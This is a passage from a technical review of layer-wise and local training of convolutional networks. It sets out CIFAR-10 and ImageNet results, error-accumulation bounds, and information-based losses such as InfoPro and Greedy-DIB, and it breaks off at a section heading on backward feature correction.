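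The k = 1 case is appealing partly because it turns training a deep network into a sequence of one-hidden-layer problems, and mathematicians understand networks with one hidden layer much better than deep ones.

Convolutional networks usually reduce the resolution as they get deeper. A common method is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values. To avoid losing information, Belilovsky and colleagues used invertible downsampling, which splits each map into four maps of half the resolution, one for each position within a 2 × 2 square. A 224 × 224 colour image, stored as 3 maps, becomes 12 maps of 112 × 112, and both versions contain 150,528 numbers.

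The choice of downsampling method mattered little. On CIFAR-10 with k = 1, invertible downsampling gave 88.3% accuracy, max-pooling 88.0%, convolutions that skip every other position 87.8%, and averaging 87.6%. In related CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard deviation between random starting points was 0.58 points, so most of these differences could be noise. Invertible downsampling also preserves information only during the downsampling itself, and the convolution and ReLU that follow can still discard what later layers need.

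### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers usually report ImageNet results as top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which one of its first five guesses is right. Belilovsky and colleagues compared their networks with AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wide use of deep learning in computer vision, and with VGG, a later family of networks built from 3 × 3 convolutions.

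| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise, k = 1 | 88.3% | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| Layer-wise, k = 2 | 90.4% | 65.7% | 86.3% |
| Layer-wise, k = 3 | 91.7% | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| AlexNet, end to end | 89.0% | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| VGG, end to end (VGG-13 on ImageNet) | 92.5% | 69.9% | 89.3% |

Even the linear heads beat AlexNet on ImageNet. A network with a single hidden layer reached only 12.3%, so most of the accuracy came from stacking layers greedily. Top-5 accuracy rose from about 23% after the first layer to about 80% after the eighth, although the last two layers added less than one point.

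AlexNet and VGG have different architectures from the layer-wise networks, so comparisons with them reveal little about the gap between layer-wise and end-to-end training. Two other comparisons hold the network fixed. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network with k = 1 reached 89.7% when trained end to end, 1.4 points more than when trained layer by layer, but end-to-end training needed five times as much GPU memory. On ImageNet, Belilovsky and colleagues trained VGG-11 layer by layer with k = 3 for every convolutional layer except the last, which trained with VGG's own classifier. Trained this way, the network reached 67.6% top-1 accuracy, against 67.9% end to end, and both versions reached 88.0% top-5. A weighted average of the predictions of all the heads reached 70.1%, but this comparison is less even because it uses the heads as extra networks at test time.

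The results for different k don't isolate the effect of head depth. The k = 1 networks were wider and used no batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's inputs that makes training easier). The finished k = 3 network also keeps its last head, which adds two layers to the eight trained greedily. The size of that last head seems to matter much less. Reducing its width cut the k = 3 ImageNet network from 102 million to 46 million parameters, and top-5 accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 88.5%.

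### Linear separability and deeper heads

Belilovsky and colleagues trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with k = 1, 2 and 3 to see how the different heads affect the layers beneath them. They then froze the networks and trained new classifiers on each layer's output. Some of these classifiers were linear, to measure linear separability, and others were small convolutional networks with one or two hidden layers.

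With k = 1, the local loss trains directly for linear separability, which rose at every layer. It rose faster in the early layers than with deeper heads (k = 2 or 3), but it levelled off sooner and ended lower, even though the local losses for the deeper heads don't directly train for linear separability. The small convolutional classifiers also improved much more from layer to layer when k was above 1.

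So training each layer for the highest linear separability isn't the best way to reach high linear separability at the top layer. The three-bit example suggests why, since the deeper head there benefited from evidence that the linear head could not use.

*Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in much deeper networks. Compared with end-to-end training, most of the local methods they tested produced early layers with higher linear separability and middle and final layers with much lower separability. Their own method builds each head by copying the designs of an evenly spaced sample of the later layers, but gives the head its own weights. This brings the head closer in form to the real upper layers, and a head made of those layers themselves would make U equal to V.

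They tested it on CIFAR-10 with residual networks (ResNets), in which each small group of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Each such group trained on its own loss, and the number of layers in the largest heads varied from two to six:

| Layers in the largest heads | ResNet-32, 16 separate blocks | ResNet-110, 55 separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.12% | 90.98% |
| 3 | 92.26% | 92.62% |
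| 4 | 93.08% | 93.22% |
| 5 | 93.38% | 93.75% |
| 6 | 93.47% | 93.96% |
| End to end | 93.73% | 94.61% |

The first extra layers help most. As the heads get deeper, the intermediate representations also become more similar, by a standard statistical measure, to those of a network trained end to end.

Deeper heads reduce the speedup from training blocks separately. Ma and colleagues estimate that with perfect parallel hardware, training takes about (d + 1)/(L + 1) as long as backpropagation, where d is the head depth and L the number of separate blocks. For ResNet-110, that is 3/56, or about 5%, with two-layer heads and 7/56, or 12.5%, with six-layer heads. Deeper heads also increase total computation, so Ma and colleagues use shorter heads for blocks nearer the output.

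Belilovsky, Leconte and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs for Synchronous and Asynchronous Distributed Learning*, measured more directly how much computation the heads need. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, heads with two convolutional layers gave 92.2% accuracy but needed twice as much computation as the largest layer they were training. Heads that first averaged the maps down to a 2 × 2 grid and then applied a small fully connected network needed only 0.7% as much computation as that layer, and accuracy fell to 90.6%. A design in between needed 4% as much and reached 91.2%. Small heads therefore provide most of the benefit, and gaining the last point or so of accuracy takes far more computation.

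### Why a new layer need not raise the training loss

Belilovsky and colleagues prove that adding a layer on top need not make the training loss worse, provided the new layer doesn't change the resolution. The proof builds a new layer that does nothing:

1. The output xⱼ of the previous layer has passed through a ReLU, so it contains no negative numbers.
2. Give the new layer filters that copy their input, with a weight of 1 at the centre of the matching map, 0 everywhere else and no bias. Then Wxⱼ = xⱼ.
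3. Applying the ReLU again changes nothing, because ρ(xⱼ) = xⱼ when no entry is negative.
4. Put the previous layer's head on top. It receives the same input as before, so it makes the same predictions and has the same loss.

The best new layer and head must do at least as well as this copy. If training starts from the copy and keeps the best setting it finds, the loss cannot rise. The argument depends on the ReLU because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. A sigmoid, for example, would turn 0.5 into 0.62 and so alter the representation.

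The comparison is with the network one layer shorter, as in Hinton and colleagues' theorem about deep belief nets, not with the best network of the new depth. In the three-bit example, once the first layer has dropped x₁ or x₂, every later layer can copy its input and keep the loss at 0.500 nats. That satisfies the proposition, although the network could have reached zero loss. The proposition applies only to the training data, so a new layer can still make the network worse on new images.

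### How errors add up

In practice, training never solves each layer's problem exactly. A second proposition bounds the effect of these errors. Let xⱼ* be the representation after j layers if training solved every layer's problem perfectly, and x̂ⱼ the one that real training produces. Both start from the same input x. Write ‖x‖ for the size of a representation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dⱼ for the drift ‖xⱼ* − x̂ⱼ‖. The proof needs three conditions:

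- **Limited growth.** No exactly trained layer increases the distance between two inputs, and its bias has size at most B. Each layer can then add at most B to the size of the representation, so ‖xⱼ*‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + jB.
- **Small error at each layer.** When real training receives the exact representation xⱼ*, the layer it produces gives an output within ε(1 + ‖xⱼ*‖) of the exact layer's output.
- **Stability.** If real training receives two slightly different versions of the input, the outputs of the two resulting layers differ by no more than the inputs did.

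Now compare the two networks after one more layer. Between the exact output and the real one, insert the output that real training would give if it started from the exact input xⱼ*. The distance from the exact output to this intermediate one is at most ε(1 + ‖xⱼ*‖), by the condition on the error at each layer. The distance from the intermediate output to the real one is at most dⱼ, by stability. Adding the two gives

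dⱼ₊₁ ≤ dⱼ + ε(1 + ‖xⱼ*‖) ≤ dⱼ + ε(1 + ‖x‖ + jB)

The drift starts at zero, so summing over J layers gives

d_J ≤ ε [ J + J‖x‖ + B · J(J − 1)/2 ]

With ε = 0.01, an input of size 1 and B = 1, the first layer adds at most 0.02 to the drift, the second 0.03 and the tenth 0.11. The bound on the total drift is 0.65 after 10 layers and 2.30 after 20, while the exact representation may have grown to size 11 after 10 layers and 21 after 20. The bound grows with J² because the permitted error at each layer grows with the size of the representation. If the biases were zero, each layer would add at most 0.02, and the bounds after 10 and 20 layers would be 0.20 and 0.40.

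The stability condition keeps these numbers small. Suppose instead that each layer could double the drift it received and then add 0.01 of its own. The drift could be 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 10 layers the bound would be 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, and after 20 layers it would be more than 10,000.

Stability is a strong assumption because it concerns the whole training process, not only the finished layer. If a layer has room for only one of two features that predict the label almost equally well, a tiny change in the input could switch which feature it learns and completely change its output.

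Some experiments suggest that errors don't compound badly in practice, at least in shallow networks. After training each layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Belilovsky and colleagues removed half of its 128 filters and let the head adjust before training the next layer. The finished network reached 87.6%, against 87.5% for a network of the same size trained end to end. In their 2021 experiments, they trained all the layers of a six-layer network at once, so the upper layers learned from unfinished lower ones. The fourth layer soon caught up with the same layer in a network trained sequentially. When they slowed down one layer of a five-layer network, accuracy held until that layer was about 1.2 times slower than the rest, and fell only slightly when it was twice as slow. These tests don't confirm the stability condition itself, because they measure accuracy, and two very different representations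 can give the same accuracy.

### Which optimum the bound refers to

Belilovsky and colleagues write that if each layer's training comes close to optimal, the whole algorithm's solution will be close to optimal too. "Optimal" here means the result of solving each greedy problem exactly, one after another. The bound measures the distance from that greedy solution, not from the best network that joint training could find.

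In the three-bit example, a perfect solver has ε = 0, so the bound on the drift is zero, but the network remains at 0.500 nats. Training each layer better cannot fix this, because it only brings the network closer to the wrong target. Arnold and Ollivier's theorem does bound the distance from the global optimum, but it requires the bottom layer to be trained against the best conceivable upper layers, and an auxiliary head with one or two hidden layers doesn't represent those.

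The VGG-11 result, not the proposition, is therefore the evidence that the greedy solution can be nearly as good as joint training. A small drift means that training carried out the greedy plan well, but only a comparison with end-to-end training can show whether the plan was good.

The same limit applies to more recent theory about simultaneous training. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) studies the Forward-Forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to give a high score to real examples and a low score to false ones. It proves that the average excess of the local losses shrinks quickly towards a floor, though the shifting inputs to each layer may keep it from going lower. The proof uses a residual network in which each of the L layers can amplify a change from below by a factor of at most 1 + ρ/L, where ρ measures how sensitive the layers are. The whole network therefore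 amplifies a change by at most e^ρ, however deep it is, unlike in the doubling example. The proof gives only an upper bound on the floor, and it holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values. It also measures the excess against the best value of each layer's own loss, so a network with zero excess could still be far from the best one.

### Where the method stalls

Belilovsky and colleagues did not cover residual networks or very deep networks in their 2019 work. ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, had already reached 78.3% on ImageNet when trained end to end, well above any of their results. Later experiments showed that the gap between layer-wise and end-to-end training is larger in such networks.

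Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, reran the 2019 method on several architectures:

| Network | CIFAR-10, layer-wise | CIFAR-10, end to end | CIFAR-100, layer-wise | CIFAR-100, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.37% | 90.37% | 65.42% | 68.64% |
| VGG-16 | 89.59% | 92.64% | 67.92% | 72.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.40% | 93.02% | 69.72% | 75.61% |

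On CIFAR-10, the five extra layers of VGG-16 added 2.3 points with end-to-end training and 0.2 points with layer-wise training. The gap was also wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. There was almost no gap on two traffic-sign datasets, where every method scored above 97%.

The position of the extra layers matters as well. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Why Layer-Wise Learning is Hard to Scale-up and a Possible Solution*, varied the number of convolutions between the pooling steps of a VGG network. They used a local loss that also rewards a layer for giving similar outputs to images of the same class. On CIFAR-10 they found:

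| Convolutions in each stage, from input to output | Layer-wise | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 89.20% | 92.03% |
| 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 89.14% | 92.21% |
| 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 87.69% | 92.50% |

Adding three layers near the output barely reduced the accuracy of layer-wise training, but adding two near the input reduced it by 1.45 points. End-to-end training improved slightly in both cases. This is consistent with the proposition about copying, which covers only layers added on top. A layer inserted near the input changes what all the layers above it receive.

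Residual networks keep the resolution high for longer than VGG networks do, so more of their layers work on large, detailed maps. In the same experiments, ResNet-18 reached 86.94% when trained layer by layer and 92.45% when trained end to end. With twice as many blocks in every stage, it reached 79.84% and 89.98%. Moving ResNet-50's blocks towards the output, without changing their total number, raised the layer-wise result from 85.60% to 89.81% and cut the gap to end-to-end training from about 4 points to 0.7.

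Researchers disagree about the cause. Ma, Yu and colleagues blame the poor separability of early layers, which a local loss trains to classify images before their features separate the classes well. Trinh (2019), in *Greedy layerwise training of convolutional neural networks*, found across many architectures that accuracy stops improving after a critical layer, and attributed this to overfitting in the early layers. The ImageNet network with k = 1 also overfitted, with 87% accuracy on its training images. Overfitting would help to explain a result of Lyu and colleagues, who penalized the amount of information in each layer's output. On CIFAR-10 this raised VGG-16's accuracy from 89.59% to 92.21% and ResNet-18's from 90.40% to 91.73%. If lost information were the whole problem, as the idea of information collapse suggests, the penalty should have lowered accuracy.

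Training larger blocks of layers helps too. In 2021 experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues, VGG-13 reached 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet when they trained each layer separately, 67.8% when they split it into four blocks, and 66.6% when they trained it end to end. ResNet-152 matched end-to-end training, at 74.5% against 74.4%, but only when they split it into two blocks.

Simpler local methods still trail end-to-end training on deep residual networks. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found supervised local methods about 5 to 8 points behind on ResNets of 18, 24 and 56 layers. More elaborate methods have passed the 2019 ImageNet scores. In 2024, Ma and colleagues used deeper heads to reach 76.70% on a ResNet-101 cut into 34 separately trained blocks, against 77.34% with end-to-end training. *MAN++* (2025), which feeds weights from each block into the previous block's head, reports 78.34% with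 four blocks, against 77.97% with end-to-end training.

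## ResNets cut into 2 to 16 blocks: information lost early and ways to keep it

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) investigated why local training falls behind on residual networks. They cut one network into more and more blocks and measured what information each layer's output still contained. They concluded that early blocks discard information that later blocks need, and they closed much of the gap with a local loss designed to discourage this. Later work supports part of their explanation, but in one experiment, layers that kept more information about their input made the finished network worse.

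### More blocks, larger errors

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. They did not divide its initial convolution or any of its 15 residual units, which have two convolutions each. They grouped these 16 units into K blocks of equal length and trained all the blocks simultaneously. Each auxiliary head was linear and took the average of each feature map over the image as its input.

| Blocks (K) | 1 (end to end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
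|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

With 16 blocks, where every unit learns from its own loss, the network makes more than three times as many errors as with end-to-end training. The training settings were the same, so the cuts and the added heads caused the difference. A VGG-11 network lost much less accuracy, with an error of 10.04% with four blocks and 8.10% end to end.

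### What each layer's output contains

Wang and colleagues first measured how linearly separable the classes were in each layer's output after training. In the locally trained networks, separability jumped in the first block or first few blocks and then hardly improved. In the end-to-end network, it started lower but rose gradually, most of all in the later layers, and ended higher than in the locally trained networks.

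To explain this, they estimated how much information each layer's output h kept about the input x and about the label y. The mutual information between h and y is

I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y | h)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With ten equally common classes, H(y) is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A representation that determines the label exactly keeps all 2.30 nats. One that only narrows it down to two equally likely classes keeps 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61.

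Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a large network, so Wang and colleagues estimated them with trained networks. For the input, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct the image from h and took a low reconstruction error as a sign that h had kept much of the image. For the label, they trained a new ResNet-32 to predict the label from h and used its test accuracy as the estimate.

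In the end-to-end network, the label estimate stayed level from the first layer to the last, while the input estimate fell gradually as the network discarded image details that didn't matter for the label. In the locally trained networks, both estimates fell sharply in the first few blocks.

The label estimate is similar to V, the lowest loss that later layers could reach on top of a given block, but it uses a ResNet-32 instead of the real later layers and accuracy instead of the loss. It is therefore a sensible test of whether the early blocks are optimal lower blocks, even if it doesn't measure information exactly.

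### The information collapse hypothesis

Wang and colleagues explain these results by information collapse, in which a locally trained block discards what its own small classifier can't use. The early layers of an end-to-end network can't extract all the information about the label either, but the researchers suggest that these layers may keep it along with a lot of irrelevant detail. A block that has to classify images straight away can't keep so much detail.

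A test of the idea used composite images, each a photograph with a handwritten digit placed at one of 64 positions. One network learned to recognise the digit, another the background and a third the position, so the information relevant to one network was irrelevant to the others. End-to-end training kept the information each task needed through all the layers, while local training with four blocks usually kept less of it.

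*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) still describes the loss of information useful to later layers as a major limitation of local learning.

### A loss that rewards keeping the input

The obvious remedy is to reward each block for keeping information about its input. But a block that copies its input keeps everything and learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted a loss that keeps as much as possible while discarding what is irrelevant. They call anything that affects the image but is independent of the label a nuisance, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. If r* is the nuisance that h has kept the most information about, their loss, InfoPro (short for "information propagation"), is

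L = α [ −I(h; x) + β I(h; r*) ]

The number α sets the weight of the local loss relative to the final block's loss, and β sets how strongly the loss penalises irrelevant information. Computing L would require separating out everything irrelevant in h, which is not feasible. Wang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, in four steps:

1. The block sees the label and the nuisance only through the image, so h can't contain more information about the two together than about the image: I(h; (y, r*)) ≤ I(h; x).
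2. The left-hand side splits into I(h; r*) + I(h; y | r*), where the second term is the information h gives about the label once r* is known.
3. Since r* is independent of the label, knowing it can't reduce what h reveals about the label. So I(h; y | r*) ≥ I(h; y), and therefore I(h; r*) ≤ I(h; x) − I(h; y).
4. Substituting this into L gives

L ≤ −λ₁ I(h; x) − λ₂ I(h; y), with λ₁ = α(1 − β) and λ₂ = αβ

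Training can lower this bound by attaching two small networks to the block, a decoder that reconstructs the image from h and an auxiliary head that predicts the label. The loss is λ₁ times the reconstruction error plus λ₂ times the head's cross-entropy. With λ₁ = 0, it is the ordinary local loss.

The nuisance no longer appears in the formula. When both weights are positive, the bound rewards keeping information about the image and the label, and no term rewards discarding anything. A block therefore discards irrelevant detail only because it lacks the capacity to keep everything.

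### How tight the bound is

If the image determines the label, the bound exceeds the true loss by at most

λ₂ [ I(x; y) − I(h; y) ]

The proof uses Achille and Soatto's result that every image can be written as a function of its label y and a nuisance r̃ independent of the label. Information about the image is then the same as information about y and r̃ together, so I(h; x) = I(h; r̃) + I(h; y | r̃). By definition, h contains at least as much information about r* as about r̃, so the slack in step 3 is at most I(h; y | r̃) − I(h; y). The term I(h; y | r̃) can't exceed the label's entropy H(y), which equals I(x; y) when the image determines the label.

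With ten equally common classes, the label carries 2.30 nats of information. If a block has kept 2.0 of them, the bound is at most 0.30 λ₂ too high. If it has kept only 1.0, the bound may be as much as 1.30 λ₂ too high. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the blocks that have lost the most label information, which are the ones the loss is meant to repair.

Wang and colleagues checked the difference on a ResNet-110 with two blocks and found that it shrank during training. They had no independent value for I(x; y), so they used the estimate from an end-to-end network, assuming that this network had lost no information about y.

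### How much reconstruction helps

They compared InfoPro with decoupled greedy learning, the simultaneous method of Belilovsky and colleagues, and gave both the same auxiliary head of one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. This separates the effect of the better head from that of the decoder. The figures are test errors for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The last column replaces the head's cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart.

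| Blocks | Linear head | Larger head | Larger head and decoder | Contrastive head and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 8.13% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.64% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.40% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 14.23% | 12.75% |

With 16 blocks, the larger head reduced error by 8.4 percentage points and the decoder by another 2.0. With four blocks, the reductions were 4.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from a head that could better extract label information, although the decoder helped at every number of blocks tested. In an ablation with eight blocks and the contrastive head, removing either the decoder or the larger head raised the error from 11.13% to between 14% and 16%, and removing both raised it to 21.19%.

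Extra computation doesn't explain InfoPro's lower error. When Wang and colleagues made a locally trained ResNet-110 deeper so that it used as much computation as InfoPro, its error with 16 blocks fell only from 18.92% to 17.35%, compared with 9.90% for InfoPro.

InfoPro matched end-to-end training only with few blocks. On ResNet-110, the error was 6.42% with two blocks, against 6.50% end to end, but rose to 7.30% with four. The match with two blocks may partly reflect a weak baseline, since Ma, Wu and colleagues later trained the same architecture end to end to an error of 5.39%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 cut into two blocks had a top-1 error of 21.45%, against 21.60% end to end, and used 41% less memory per processor. In an extended version, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested the method on twelve vision benchmarks and added vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of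 patches. They report that InfoPro can also train much deeper networks that do worse when trained end to end.

Sequential training did slightly worse than simultaneous training, with an error of 7.34% compared with 6.42% for a ResNet-110 split into two blocks. Wang and colleagues suggest that in simultaneous training, the changing outputs of a block still being trained act as noise and prevent overfitting.

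### Early blocks need little weight on the label

Wang and colleagues also varied the weights on reconstruction and label prediction separately for the first and third blocks of a ResNet-32 cut into four. A small label weight worked best in the first block, while a larger one in the third block improved the final accuracy. Removing the reconstruction term made the results much worse.

This fits the collapse hypothesis, but a less favorable explanation also fits. A block trained mostly to reconstruct its input may do little more than copy it and leave most of the work to the later blocks. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers could remove early layers from a trained ResNet with little effect. Copying is harmless if the later blocks are powerful enough, but as K grows, less of the network comes after each block and the last block shrinks.

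### Giving every block the image

If lost information is the problem, returning it should help. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Go beyond End-to-End Training*, tried this. They start from the data-processing inequality, which holds that no processing of a representation can add information about the label:

I(x; y) ≥ I(h₁; y) ≥ I(h₂; y) ≥ …

Each new block can match or improve on the previous block's predictions, since it could at least copy its input. But whenever a block discards useful information, it lowers the best result that later blocks can achieve. Reconstruction slows this decline but can't reverse it, because a decoder can only encourage a block to keep information that has reached it. Yu and colleagues therefore gave each block a second input. A small encoder turns the original image into a representation of the right size, and the network adds it to the previous block's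 output.

Giving the blocks the image as an extra input reduced the error of a ResNet-32 cut into 16 blocks from 16.21% to 10.32%. Giving them the output of the block before the previous one instead reduced it only to 15.30%, and giving them both reduced it to 10.14%. When the blocks already received the image, adding a reconstruction decoder made little difference, as one would expect if a decoder helps mainly by preserving information. With two or four blocks, the extra input gave little advantage over InfoPro.

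Reducing the error from 16.21% to 10.32% closes about two-thirds of the gap to the end-to-end error of 7.37%. The remaining gap can't be due to missing information, because the last block receives the whole image. That block is a single residual unit, too small to do much with an image it hasn't processed before. Restored information may not account for all of the improvement, since the encoders also add parameters and shortcuts that the original network doesn't have.

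### Retraining the upper layers

Sakamoto and Sato trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a linear head on every residual unit and again found that linear separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off. They kept the layers up to that point and retrained all the layers above them jointly. This raised test accuracy from 89.9% with layer-wise training to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for end-to-end training.

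Joint training of the upper layers recovered only 0.9 of the 4.9 points. If the lower layers had formed an optimal lower block and the upper layers had trained well, accuracy should have come close to 94.8%. Sakamoto and Sato take the shortfall as support for information collapse.

The lower layers may instead have kept the information but made the training images so easy to separate that the retrained layers received almost no error signal to push them towards features that generalise better. By the end of training, the layer-wise network separated its training images perfectly and did worse only on new ones. The experiment shows that the damage was done in the lower layers, but not whether the information was gone or merely hard to learn from.

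### Measuring dependence without a trained reader

Sakamoto and Sato wanted a measure that doesn't rely on training another network. Mutual information is hard to use directly, because it can be infinite between an input and a continuous representation computed from it without randomness. Limited numerical precision makes it finite on a real computer, but estimating it would require finding how often each of an enormous number of possible states occurs.

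They used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, instead. It compares two tables of similarities. One table records how similar each pair of examples is in the representation, and the other how similar they are in the input or the label. HSIC is high when pairs that are similar in one table tend to be similar in the other. For m examples, with similarity tables K₁ and K₂, the estimate is

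HSIC = Tr(K₁ H K₂ H) / (m − 1)²

Here the matrix H subtracts the row and column averages from a table, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

Suppose there are four images, two cats and two dogs, and a pair's label similarity is 1 if they share a class and 0 otherwise. If a layer maps the two cats to one point and the two dogs to another far away, its similarity table matches the label table and HSIC is 4/9 (about 0.44). If it instead maps each cat to the same point as a dog, with the two pairs far apart, HSIC is 0. HSIC is also 0 if the layer maps all four images to the same point.

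Sakamoto and Sato used a normalised version, which corrects for how much each variable varies on its own. Under certain conditions, it equals chi-squared mutual information, a quantity related to mutual information. They could estimate it only on small batches, which biases the result, so they tracked each layer over time and avoided comparing values between layers.

### Different roles for different layers

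For a five-layer network on MNIST, layer-wise and end-to-end training gave similar curves and similar accuracy. The two differed more on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues found the same trend for accuracy, with almost no gap on MNIST and a gap of 8 to 13 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs) for a very deep residual network. They caution that their local and end-to-end methods used different optimisers, which may account for some of the gap.

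On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, end-to-end training first raised and then lowered the dependence of the middle layers on both the input and the label. In the layers near the output, dependence on the input fell slightly while dependence on the label stayed high. Sakamoto and Sato call this pattern layer-role differentiation. With layer-wise training, both dependences fell in every layer. They argue that layer-wise training makes every layer do the same kind of work because it gives every layer the same objective. Backpropagation lets the middle layers compress while the final layers retain the information the task requires.

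The falling label dependence of the middle layers does not necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that end-to-end networks keep their label information. Wang and colleagues compared the layers of a finished network, whereas Sakamoto and Sato followed one layer during training. Wang and colleagues also used a trained ResNet-32 as their measure, which can separate mixed classes. Sakamoto and Sato used HSIC with a fixed similarity function, which falls when classes mix, even if a later layer could separate them again.

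Sakamoto and Sato see a possible benefit in such mixing. Earlier work by Frosst, Papernot and Hinton suggested that hidden layers that keep the classes entangled lead to better final classification. Sakamoto and Sato prove that lowering HSIC with the label raises a lower bound on a measure of entanglement. This makes the connection plausible but doesn't establish it, because the measure itself may not rise when its lower bound does.

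They then added a reward for dependence on the input to every layer's local loss. Dependence on both the input and the label rose throughout training, but accuracy fell, and smaller rewards didn't improve accuracy. InfoPro also rewards keeping information about the input, yet it reduced errors. One difference is that Wang and colleagues tuned the weights for the first and last of the locally trained blocks and let the others vary in between, whereas Sakamoto and Sato gave each layer the same reward. Their result shows that higher dependence in every layer isn't enough to make the layers work together.

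*MAN++* also compares each layer of locally trained networks with the corresponding layer of end-to-end ones, using centred kernel alignment, which is HSIC rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It reports that with purely local losses, similarity dropped below 0.60 in the early layers and did not recover in later ones.

### Does end-to-end training already go layer by layer?

Lyu and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from end-to-end training. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes over the data and compared the layers during training with those of the finished network, using an estimate of mutual information based on similarity tables. The early layers approached their final state quickly, while the deeper ones took much longer. In a two-dimensional plot of the distances between layers, the early and middle layers of VGG-16 barely moved during training, while the deep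 ones moved a lot. They conclude that end-to-end training implicitly trains a network layer by layer.

They also found that a layer's information about the label kept rising during training, while its total information rose and then fell. From this they derived Greedy-DIB, the method behind the results with an information penalty in the previous section. DIB stands for "deterministic information bottleneck". The local loss is

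cross-entropy of the head + β H(h)

where H(h) is the entropy of the layer's output. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, the penalty raised layer-wise accuracy from 83.27% to 84.66%, level with the 84.63% that backpropagation reached. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it raised accuracy to 72.03%, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to end-to-end training.

An early layer in an end-to-end network may settle first, but it learns from an error signal that has come back through every later layer. In backward feature correction, which a later section covers, later layers even improve features that earlier ones have already learned. If end-to-end training were equivalent to layer-wise training, Sakamoto and Sato's retrained upper layers should have performed nearly as well on top of layers trained on their own losses as on top of jointly trained ones, but they scored four points lower.

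The evidence for a single pattern of compression is also limited, because Lyu and colleagues plot information over time only for layers late in the networks. Even the ResNet-18 layer they label "shallow" is in the last of the network's four stages. Sakamoto and Sato also saw the layers near the output keep their dependence on the label while losing some dependence on the input. The two papers disagree mainly about whether the same objective suits the middle layers, which Lyu and colleagues' plots don't cover.

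### Opposite terms in the same formula

Greedy-DIB and InfoPro both beat the plain local loss, although Greedy-DIB penalises information about the input and InfoPro rewards it. The two losses share a formula but give this term opposite signs. InfoPro's bound allows β to be greater than 1, which makes λ₁ negative. The loss then penalises I(h; x) and still rewards information about the label. This is the Greedy-DIB loss, because I(h; x) equals H(h) in a network without randomness. Wang and colleagues ruled out negative values because performance had already dropped sharply as λ₁ approached zero.

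Network width may explain why both signs can work. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-32 has 16 to 64 feature maps per layer, whereas ResNet-18 and VGG-16 have 64 to 512. A narrow network has less room for information that its local loss doesn't use, while a wide one has room for details that let it memorise the training images, so a penalty may help it generalise. Neither group tested both signs on the same network, so this is a guess.

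### Information depends on the reader

Greedy-DIB discards information but still raises accuracy on new images. The later layers can learn the label more easily from what remains.

In the strict sense, a layer loses information about the label only when images of different classes become indistinguishable in its output. These studies instead estimate the information that a particular reader can decode from the output, which Xu and colleagues defined as usable information. The reader may be a linear classifier, a small decoder, a ResNet-32 or a fixed similarity function. A poor score can mean that the information is gone, or that the reader is too weak to decode it or overfits the training images.

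The three-bit example shows that reconstruction can't make up for a weak auxiliary head. Any two of the three bits predict the missing one with 80% accuracy, so every pair has the same reconstruction error, 0.500 nats. The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't favor any pair, and which pair the layer keeps still depends on the head. Reconstruction would help if the layer had room for all three bits, because it would then favor keeping the ones that a linear head ignores.

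The early layers of a ResNet-32 do have such room. They turn an image of 3,072 numbers into 16 maps of 32 × 32, or 16,384 numbers, which may be why a decoder helps there. The head still matters, however. Wang and colleagues changed only the head on a ResNet-110 cut into eight blocks, all trained with a decoder and the contrastive loss. The error was 10.63% without a convolutional layer in the head, 8.93% with one and 7.87% with two.

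## Polynomials that seem to need joint training: backward feature correction

A layer can also learn the wrong features without losing any information. If part of the target is too complicated for the layer to represent, its local loss still pushes it to approximate that part as well as it can, which distorts what it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, studied polynomials for which this happens. They proved that a deep network trained end to end can learn these polynomials efficiently, because the later layers fit the complicated part and training then corrects the errors in the earlier layers. They also claimed that layer-wise training can't do this, but supported the claim only with an informal argument and experiments. At least one later paper treats the claim as settled.

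### Networks that square their inputs

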